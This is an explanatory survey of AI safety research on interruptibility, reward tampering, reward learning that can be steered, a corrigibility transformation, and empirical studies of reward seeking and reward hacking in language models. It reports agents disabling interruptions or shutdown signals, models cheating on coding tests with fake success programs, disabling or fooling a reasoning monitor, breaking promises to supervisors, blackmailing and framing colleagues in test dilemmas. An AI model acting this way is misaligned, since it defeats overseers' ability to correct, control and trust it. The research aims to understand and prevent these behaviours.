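Q-learning estimates the value of going out from the best action available outside. The best action is always to carry a box, so the estimate settles at 1, and the robot prefers going out over sorting. Sarsa estimates it from the action the robot actually takes next. Half of those actions earn 1 and half earn 0, so its estimate settles at 0.5, and the robot stays indoors. If the rain had ruined half the boxes instead, both algorithms would have correctly learned 0.5, because the ruined boxes would be part of the task.

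Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite being interrupted, it learns to choose the actions that would be best if nobody interrupted it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property and Sarsa doesn't. Sarsa gains it with a small change, which is to update using an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the action the interruption forced. They also prove that an idealised agent, which learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, can be safely interruptible, so intelligence alone doesn't make an agent resist interruption.

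The proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every state, which constant interruptions could prevent. Pressing the button must therefore sometimes fail to interrupt the agent, though the chance of success rises towards 1 during training. The paper leaves open whether all algorithms can be made safe in this way. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, among those that are not safely interruptible without modification. In its test, the agent has a 50% chance of being stopped in a corridor, but a nearby button turns the interruptions off, so an agent that maximises its reward presses that button first.

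*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) calls this approach "ignorance", because the agent behaves as if the interruption will never happen. That can be a disadvantage when people want the agent to prepare for the interruption. For example, a robot that shuts down at 2 a.m. every night should first put down whatever it is carrying. Orseau and Armstrong think scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

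### When the agent can edit its own reward

An agent may also be able to change its own reward function. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds, but the program initially rewards rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the reward. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1.

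| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| Adds up whatever rewards it will receive | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Judges the future by its present reward, and expects later changes to alter its behaviour | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Judges the future by its present reward, and ignores later changes | Neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, and ends up collecting diamonds |
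| Treats the user's correction as evidence of what the user wants | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

The agent that ignores later changes resembles Q-learning in the warehouse. It plans as if it will follow its present reward forever, so it gains nothing by protecting that reward. It also won't protect its reward from accidents, and it receives the correction only because it happens to pass the user.

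Everitt and colleagues show that this agent has no incentive to influence its reward function, given two assumptions. The reward must depend on the state of the world and not on the reward function itself. The reward function must also affect the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read the reward function, for example, the agent might change it to convince them that the agent would cooperate.

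Tampering with the information that goes into the reward function is a separate problem. A self-driving car might find a GPS bug that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stop driving. One solution is to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs instead of from its sensors. An agent that tapes a picture of a diamond over its camera may still believe that the goal area is empty, in which case it would get no reward. This solution works only if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly and the agent has no incentive to change how it represents them.

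### Choosing whom to ask

An agent that learns its goal from people can steer the result by choosing its teacher. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as its goal. Becoming a banker is easier, so the child can get a reward of 10 if its goal is banking but only 1 if it is medicine.

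If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it asks its mother. It would do so even if asking her lowered its reward by 1 under either goal, because it would get 10 − 1 = 9 with the banker goal and only 1 with the doctor goal. A child whose goal was already settled would get less reward by asking the mother, whichever goal it had, but this child asks her in order to end up with the easier goal.

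Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that rule out different kinds of steering:

- A learning process is unriggable if the agent's choices cannot change the average of the reward functions it might learn, weighted by their probabilities. Otherwise it is riggable, like the child's process when it knows what each parent will say.
- A learning process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not alter. Otherwise it is influenceable.

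Suppose the parents always agree, and the child thinks "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely. Asking either parent then reveals a fact that was already settled, so the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the process is unriggable, because the chance of "banker" is 50% whichever parent the child asks. But it is still influenceable, because whenever the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent decides its career.

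Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove that if the set of possible worlds is large enough, any unriggable process has the same average reward functions as some uninfluenceable one, and so the same best behaviour. But the matching uninfluenceable process can look strange. In the example of the independent parents, it includes a world where the true goal is 1.5 times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

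An unriggable process can still be manipulated. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can change the reward so that it earns 1 if the other side wins instead. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is 50% whether or not it does this, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses its goal.

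Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the goal by what would have happened if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. In their example, an agent is told to maximise whatever people write in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write its own instructions and put them in the envelope. If its goal is instead to maximise what people would have written had they never turned it on, doing this achieves nothing.

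They tested this on a small grid where each step lowers the reward by 0.1. The default policy was to walk to the mother, so her answer counted as correct. These are the rewards that each agent's best policy earns by her answer:

| What the parents would say | Ordinary learner | Counterfactual learner |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5, because it walks to the mother to hear an answer it already knows | 9.9 |
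| Both "doctor" | −0.1, because it avoids asking and takes the banker's money | 0.9 |
| Independent coin tosses | 2.45, because it asks the father, who is closer | 5.0 |

In the second row, the ordinary learner expects to earn 4.9. Until it asks, its goal is an equal mixture of the two careers, and it knows that asking would leave it with the harder one.

The counterfactual method makes it harder for people to change their minds. Everitt and colleagues note that the agent may ignore a real correction if nobody would have made it under the default policy. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable", so designers have to settle a lot in advance. An uninfluenceable process also doesn't stop an agent from seeking information by bad means, such as forcing the user to answer questions. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the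 two approaches, so that the agent learns its goal by an uninfluenceable process but plans as if nobody will ever change that process. The agent then has no reason to stop people from replacing it.

### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, gives a recipe for making nearly any goal open to change. The paper first appeared in October 2025. The designer adds a choice to every action: the agent can accept or refuse any update that arrives through an approved channel during that step. Refusing has no cost. The agent then receives the reward

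R_C = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ if it chose to accept, or Q(s, a, refuse) if it chose to refuse.

Here Q is the return the agent could expect under its original goal if it took action a and refused updates, and δ is a small bonus. The agent maximises only its immediate reward, like an agent trained with MONA, but the score comes from its own prediction instead of a person's approval.

Suppose a robot heading for a target has a 40% chance of receiving a shutdown signal on the way. Reaching the target is worth 10, and shutting down first is worth 0. A detour to disable the signal lowers the value of the trip to 9. With δ = 0.5, the options compare as follows:

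| Action | Original goal | After the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight and refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight and accept | 6 | 10.5 |
| Disable the signal and refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the signal and accept | 9 | 9.5 |

The robot goes straight to the target and accepts a shutdown if the signal comes. It gets the bonus for being willing to accept, whether or not a signal arrives, so it has no reason to provoke one. The warehouse robot, by contrast, could collect its compensation of 12 only if the switch took place.

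The method relies on the robot losing nothing when it refuses a signal. If refusing reduced the value by 5, going straight and refusing would be worth 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 8 on average, less than the 9 from disabling the signal, so the transformed robot would take the detour. The method also doesn't discourage the robot from blocking updates when it loses nothing by doing so, so Hudson recommends making any disruption of the update channel at least slightly reduce the value the robot gets.

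Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible and that, until someone requests an update, the agent does as well on the original goal as before. The proof assumes that the original goal doesn't include its own preservation, and that the outcome of an action doesn't depend on which goal the agent has. An extension lets the agent also refuse updates on behalf of helpers it builds, so that building a correctable helper has no disadvantage, and penalizes the agent for building helpers that can't be corrected. This requires a list of the actions that create such helpers.

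In one experiment, agents crossed a grid with two tiles that could shut them down, only one of which was an approved channel. Each tile sent its signal 90% of the time, and the agents could disable either one. When both were active, agents with the transformed goal accepted the approved shutdown in 89% of 64 training runs. Every alternative, including agents with a large reward for shutting down, accepted it in fewer than 10% of runs. Agents that could not refuse a shutdown signal never accepted the approved shutdown in this setting, and they disabled the approved signal in 62.5% of runs.

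In a second experiment, agents picked fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update. Here, large rewards for updates worked about as well as the transformation, but agents given those rewards often ignored ripe fruit beside them to go and trigger an update. This is what we would expect from too much compensation.

Hudson also gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The models were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it found an intention to cheat. They had an option to disable the monitor, and they used it 73% of the time when their goal was to pass the tests. When the prompt described the transformed goal instead, they disabled it 1% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. They still tried to cheat on 92% of the tasks, so the transformation made them much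 less likely to evade the monitor but didn't improve the underlying goal. Hudson changed only the prompt, so the experiment doesn't test whether training on the transformed reward would have the same effect.

One objection is that designers have to build a working option to refuse. If training goes wrong and the agent keeps its original goal, refusing is the best thing it can do. Another is that Q is unknown in any realistic task, so the agent has to learn to predict it. Hudson notes that a predictor trained for accuracy may influence the agent towards actions that are easier to predict, and proposes removing this incentive by having two predictors compete.

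People also want more from a correctable system than accepting updates. An agent can do serious damage before anyone requests an update, or block a signal as a side effect of something else. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) adds further requirements, which Hudson summarises as keeping people informed enough to know when to request a shutdown and making sure the shutdown itself does no harm. Under the transformation, whether the agent does either still depends on its original goal. The transformation also doesn't determine who should control the approved channel, and Hudson warns that somebody could use that channel to turn a beneficial system towards private interests.

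### When the agent can change what people want

All these methods treat the person's wishes as a fixed source of correction, but an agent may be able to change those wishes too. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more "likes". *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) warns that an agent that learns from people's amendments has an incentive to manipulate them into removing safeguards. If a manipulated person sends an update through an approved channel, it looks the same as any other update.

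*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies people whose preferences change over time. Hudson describes its focus as which moment's preferences an agent should use. The answer matters, for example, when an app can show someone science articles or angry political posts. At first, the person values the articles at 3 and the posts at 1. After a month of posts, they value the articles at 0 and the posts at 5. A month of articles would leave their initial values unchanged.

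| Standard for judging the app | Articles | Posts | What the app shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's preferences at the start | 3 | 1 | Articles |
| The preferences they end up with | 3 | 5 | Posts |
| The preferences they would have had without the app | 3 | 1 | Articles |
| Change people only if they prefer the result both before and after | Preferred before | Preferred after | Articles |

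Judging the app by the person's final preferences gives it a reason to change the person, just as the child had a reason to choose the easier career. The other three standards prevent this. The person's starting preferences differ from the ones they would have had without the app only if they would have changed anyway, as a teenager does over a few years. An app tied to the starting preferences would still serve a 20-year-old according to the tastes they had at 13.

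Suppose we replace the articles with television and the posts with piano practice, with the same numbers. The person starts out preferring television, but after a month of practice they love the piano and have lost interest in television. The three standards that protected the person from the angry posts now keep them away from the piano, while the standard that failed before gives the answer many people would want.

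No standard based only on these numbers can distinguish the two cases, because the numbers are the same in both. Asking the person in advance whether they want the change might help. Many people who don't enjoy practising would like to enjoy it, while few would ask an app to make them angrier. But an agent that can change someone's preferences may also be able to change their answer.

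## Do language models keep auxiliary signals as goals?

The theorems in earlier sections identify the best policy for a given reward, but they don't predict what a trained network will pursue when nobody is rewarding it. A language model usually receives no reward while people are using it. If a bonus or penalty from training still affects it then, it does so through habits or goals the model learned during training.

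### What reward does to a network

Reward makes whatever a network has just done more likely in similar situations, whether or not the network was thinking about reward. If a robot earns reward for sorting parcels, training strengthens its ability to read labels and its tendency to put parcels on the right shelf. Some researchers therefore argue that a trained agent does not seek reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes their view as one in which reward "chisels" patterns of thinking into a system, each tied to particular circumstances.

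Training selects agents that earn a lot of reward, but those agents need not want reward. Training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanied reward, which in CoinRun included running to the far right.

A better reply is that training on enough different tasks could favour reward-seeking over narrower habits. Suppose a model rarely reasons about what the grader will check, and much more often uses a habit suited to the particular task. If it trains on only one task, the habit has the advantage because it starts out more common. But if it trains on a thousand, each habit gets practice on only one of them, while reasoning about the grader helps on all of them. *Physics of RL* studies this in a mathematical toy model, where enough task diversity makes reward-seeking dominate even when it starts out very unlikely.

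Language models also differ from the parcel robot because they learn about rewards, tests and graders before reinforcement learning begins. They can reason about the grader from the first attempt, and training can strengthen that reasoning if it increases reward. Experiments can test whether this happens in practice.

### Which goals fit the training?

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, formally define this ambiguity. Their "training-compatible goal set" contains every reward function under which the trained agent's action is best in every state it visited in training. For CoinRun, the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level.

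The definition depends only on what the trained agent does in the states it visited. If a designer adds a bonus that changes neither the states the agent visits nor how it acts in them, the set of compatible goals stays the same. The agent may still learn a different goal within that set, because the bonus may have made that goal easier to learn.

Krakovna and Kramar then ask what happens when the agent meets a new situation and can either shut down or carry on. Suppose that under one goal compatible with its training, shutting down earns 10. Carrying on earns 8, because the agent keeps returning to a state worth 4 and its discounted visits add up to 2, so shutting down is better. If the two states' rewards are swapped, shutting down earns 4 and carrying on earns 20, so the agent avoids shutdown. The swapped goal fits the training just as well, because neither state appeared in training.

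If the agent can revisit n states often enough, every goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour avoiding it. At least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals therefore favour avoiding shutdown, which is at least 90% when n is 9.

The result assumes that training picks a goal at random from the set, that rewards are never negative, and that the agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it saw in training. Language models start out knowing a lot about what people want, so a random choice is a poor description of how they acquire goals. The proof is more useful for showing that good behaviour in training rules out few of the goals an agent might have.

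### The penalty for leaving the reference model

Designers usually begin reinforcement learning with a model that already writes fluent text. To stop it from drifting too far, they often keep a frozen copy, called the reference model, and penalise the new model for giving answers that the copy would be unlikely to give. If π(y) is the new model's probability of answer y and π_ref(y) is the reference model's, the model trains on

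r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise.

The best policy has a simple form. Since r is the same as β log(exp(r/β)), the expression above equals

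−β log[π(y)/(π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

Let Z be the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, and define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z.

The average that training maximises is then β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. Since β log Z doesn't depend on π, the average is highest when the divergence is zero, which means π equals π*. The best policy therefore gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(r/β).

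Suppose the reference model gives a poor answer, with reward 0, 90% of the time and a good answer, with reward 1, 10% of the time. At β = 1, the two weights are 0.9 and 0.1 × 2.718 = 0.27, so the best policy gives the good answer only 23% of the time. At β = 0.1, the good answer's weight is about 2,203, and the best policy gives the good answer more than 99.9% of the time.

Without the penalty, the best policy would always give the good answer. With the penalty at β = 1, that policy would score 1 − 2.3 = −1.3, which is worse than the 0.1 the model gets by staying identical to the reference. So unlike potential-based shaping, the penalty changes which policy is best, no matter how long training lasts.

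The penalty is strongest against things the reference model almost never does. If the reference model gives the rewarded answer once in a million attempts, the best policy gives it about 2% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99.8% of the time at β = 0.05. The penalty is an obstacle if the rare answer is a brilliant proof, but useful if it is a trick that fools the grader.

A main reason for using the penalty is to protect against such tricks, because a learned reward always contains errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, shows that this protection depends on how common very large errors are. Suppose the reference model produces a meaningless string once in a million answers, and the learned reward mistakenly gives that string 10,000. A model that produces the string 1% of the time raises its average reward by about 100, with a divergence of only 0.08, without becoming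 more useful. If an error that large were as rare as e^−10,000, the same change would have a divergence of about 100, and the penalty could offset the gain. When errors are "light-tailed" like this, weakening the penalty can make the best policy more useful.

These results describe the objective as designers write it. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports that widely used public software contains incorrect gradient estimators for the penalty, so training doesn't optimise the intended objective. Some designers omit the penalty. RLHF Book's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* gives the example of a seven-billion-parameter model trained without the penalty (β = 0), whose reward kept climbing over about a million attempts.

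### Rewards for steps, format and brevity

Many language models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and a designer can reward each correct step as well as the right answer. This brings back the problem of the circling bicycle. If each correct step is worth 0.1 and the right answer is worth 1, a model earns 1.5 for a five-step solution but 5 for writing fifty true, useless statements that solve nothing.

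A potential that scores how promising the whole attempt looks so far would avoid this, because restating a fact doesn't change the score. As with TACO, the guarantee weakens if the training procedure rescales the rewards.

A bonus that the model can collect only once per attempt is less dangerous. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom gave models a reward of 1 for marking off their reasoning in the required format, and a further 4 if their program also passed its tests. Their training method compares each attempt with others at the same problem. Once every attempt uses the format, they all receive the same bonus, so it no longer affects what the model learns, though the model keeps using the format.

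Length penalties are harder to classify. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and each token, a word or piece of a word, loses 0.0001. If 4,000 more tokens of reasoning would raise the chance of a right answer from 70% to 90%, the model would gain 0.2 in expected reward but lose 0.4 to the penalty, so it does better to stop early. That is the correct choice if computing time is worth that much to the designer, but if the designer only wanted to discourage rambling, the penalty has changed the goal by mistake.

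Length penalties can also affect behaviour other than length. *Side effects of length penalty in RL* describes training two small models on mathematics with such a penalty, then testing them on multiple-choice questions that came with a hint. The models became more faithful, meaning that their written reasoning more accurately described how they reached their answers. The more the penalty had shortened the reasoning, the larger the improvement. The paper also reports some examples of laziness and shortcuts. The models used a way of reasoning learned on one kind of problem to answer another, but none of this shows that they wanted to be brief.

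### Does the model follow the grader?

To find out whether a model pursues reward, researchers need a case where the rewarded action differs from the one the designer wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) created such cases by changing what models believed about their graders. They trained each model on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers that described the grader's preferences as established fact. They did not put these claims in the prompt because a model might then recognise the test and do what it thought the testers wanted.

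The simplest tests used choices of programming style that don't matter, such as single or double quotation marks. One copy of a model learned that the grader preferred single quotes and users preferred double. Another copy learned the reverse. If both copies follow the grader, their styles will differ in a predictable direction. The documents had to give the grader and users opposite preferences, because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it.

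Højmark and colleagues applied this to checkpoints (saved copies) of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. Their responses to conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little.

In a more serious test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish its task without the tool. This is how often it broke its promise:

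| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A fixed habit of finishing tasks no matter what would produce similar figures in both columns. The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted, so the results are evidence about what the model was pursuing as well as how it behaved. But the method can't show whether grader approval was a final goal. A model might seek approval for its own sake, or to avoid being modified and so protect some other goal. Højmark and colleagues note that both kinds of model would act alike in these tests.

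Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguish reward-seeking from reward hacking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work. A model can cheat by always skipping difficult tests without considering what the grader rewards, while a reward-seeker can behave well if it believes that the grader rewards good behaviour. The two seem connected, though. Training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat raised the gap in the grader's favour on one style choice from 33 to 86 percentage points.

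Making the reward visible may encourage models to keep it as a goal. Che and Wu (2026), in *Greed Is Learned*, studied models that could see a measure of their own payoff, such as a balance or score. After reinforcement learning, the models pursued the displayed payoff in new kinds of task and sacrificed the real task to do so. Designers who show an agent a running score as encouragement should probably worry about this result.

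### Does cheating spread to other behaviour?

A training signal might also change a model in ways unrelated to the task. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models in the company's own coding environments, where cheating could earn reward. They had taught the models about the cheats beforehand, through prompts or invented documents. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the models that learned to cheat also did badly on every test of wider misconduct. They sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious people and faked good behaviour.

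Three changes reduced the damage: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was allowed. The last method is called inoculation prompting. A separate paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), studies it as a general way to improve behaviour after training by asking for bad behaviour during training.

Inoculation is surprising if you think of the reward as the goal, because the reward function stays the same and the model still cheats. But permission changes what the cheating means, because the model is now doing as it was told instead of practising disobedience. Golechha and colleagues suggest that the harm spreads when a model goes from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model".

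Golechha and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with four open models. The models had to solve hard programming problems, and three cheats would pass the tests without a solution. One cheat ended the program with a success code before the tests could run. When the prompt described the cheats and told the models not to use them, all four learned to use them anyway under most settings.

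In another version, the models learned about the cheats only from invented documents. The two Olmo models learned to cheat, and the two gpt-oss models didn't. These are the results for the Olmo models after training, with two runs each:

| Model | Average misconduct across tests | Framed a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% |
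| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% |

Most of the increase came from the test about framing a colleague, so cheating had not made the models generally bad. Some of the effect may also have come from the documents, since Olmo 32B and gpt-oss-120b scored worse after being given them, before any reinforcement learning. The smaller Olmo model became slightly more prone to misconduct even in a comparison run where cheating was impossible.

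Golechha and colleagues also tried six instructions, from forbidding the cheats to asking for them. The model learned to cheat under all six, and it learned fastest when asked to cheat. The instructions had some effect on wider misconduct, but the pattern was less clear than in Anthropic's results.

In these experiments, models trained with a reference-model penalty of β = 0.02 unexpectedly learned to cheat while their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. With no penalty, they more often wrote about the cheat. The researchers saw the same effect with more random seeds and another model. A plausible explanation is that the reference model would have reasoned honestly, so the penalty discourages changes to many sentences of reasoning but has little effect on the few lines of code that cheat. If so, a signal meant to keep the model close to its earlier version may mostly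 preserve how its reasoning reads.

Yudelson and Ivanov got a different result when they left out the documents and let models discover the cheats themselves. They trained two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, in a wide range of coding environments, and both learned to cheat often. The gpt-oss model would write "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and it learned to replace a basic system program with a fake one that always reported success.

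Both models also cheated more in some new environments, including a chess task, but they showed almost no wider misconduct. Yudelson and Ivanov then tried the reverse of inoculation by telling a model that had already learned to cheat that cheating was completely unacceptable. The model never mentioned the instruction, and its cheating dropped briefly but soon returned. After about 50 more training steps, its results on the tests of wider misconduct had barely changed.

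Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned a set of tricks instead of a general drive to get reward. A model with such a drive should have looked for weaknesses wherever it could raise its score. In a maze task, the models could have found and exploited the file that calculated the reward. They did so the few times they looked, but usually they didn't look. However, the training also included a slight length penalty, which Yudelson and Ivanov suspect may have discouraged exploration. A weak auxiliary signal could therefore have made the models' drive to get reward appear weaker than it was.

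The three teams used different models, environments and documents, so it isn't clear why their results differ. Yudelson and Ivanov could make both of their models misbehave widely by training them directly on bad examples, so the models were capable of it. The documents may have taught other models to treat cheating as a single trait of a bad character.

Training signals can connect with something broader than the task being trained. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* describes models trained to navigate a neutral maze. Researchers extracted the pattern of internal activity associated with punishment in the maze and added it to the models' activity on unrelated tasks. The models became more likely to write words about failure and to describe themselves negatively. The pattern seems to track how well a model is doing relative to its goals,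 so it is evidence about how models represent success and failure, but not about which goals they have.

### Teaching the reasons

If bad behaviour can spread, a designer would like good behaviour to spread as well. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared ways of achieving this with older versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model. Their tests put the model in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing somebody, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. These are the average rates at which Claude Sonnet 4 did so after different kinds of training:

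| What the training examples contained | Amount of text | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| The model declines to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The model declines and explains its values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| The model advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

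Showing the model the right action thousands of times helped much less than showing the action together with good reasons. The advice examples, in which the user had to make the choice, worked about as well as 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the tests. The quality of the answers mattered a lot. Each had gone through a final rewrite to bring it closer to Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without that rewrite, the misconduct rate was 19%.

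The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment of misconduct. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests improved the test results without a similar improvement elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it can hide a problem that is still there.

Training models on a large set of documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though none of the stories was designed around the blackmail test. In a smaller model, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness, which could have erased what the model had learned from the documents.

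These experiments measure behaviour, and the internal reasons for the improvement are uncertain. The model behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which suggests that some of its good conduct belonged to a character it was playing. After training on the constitution, models also answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. The difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, which scored zero on the misconduct tests.

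A good score on these tests doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like those in the tests and almost never resorted to blackmail when tested, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues also say that their checks can't rule out situations in which Opus 4.5 would choose to do catastrophic harm.

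Rewards can also train a model to act against the good examples it has seen. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to make a model less likely to learn to cheat in environments that reward cheating. They conclude that developers also need a way to make the rewards consistent with the constitution.
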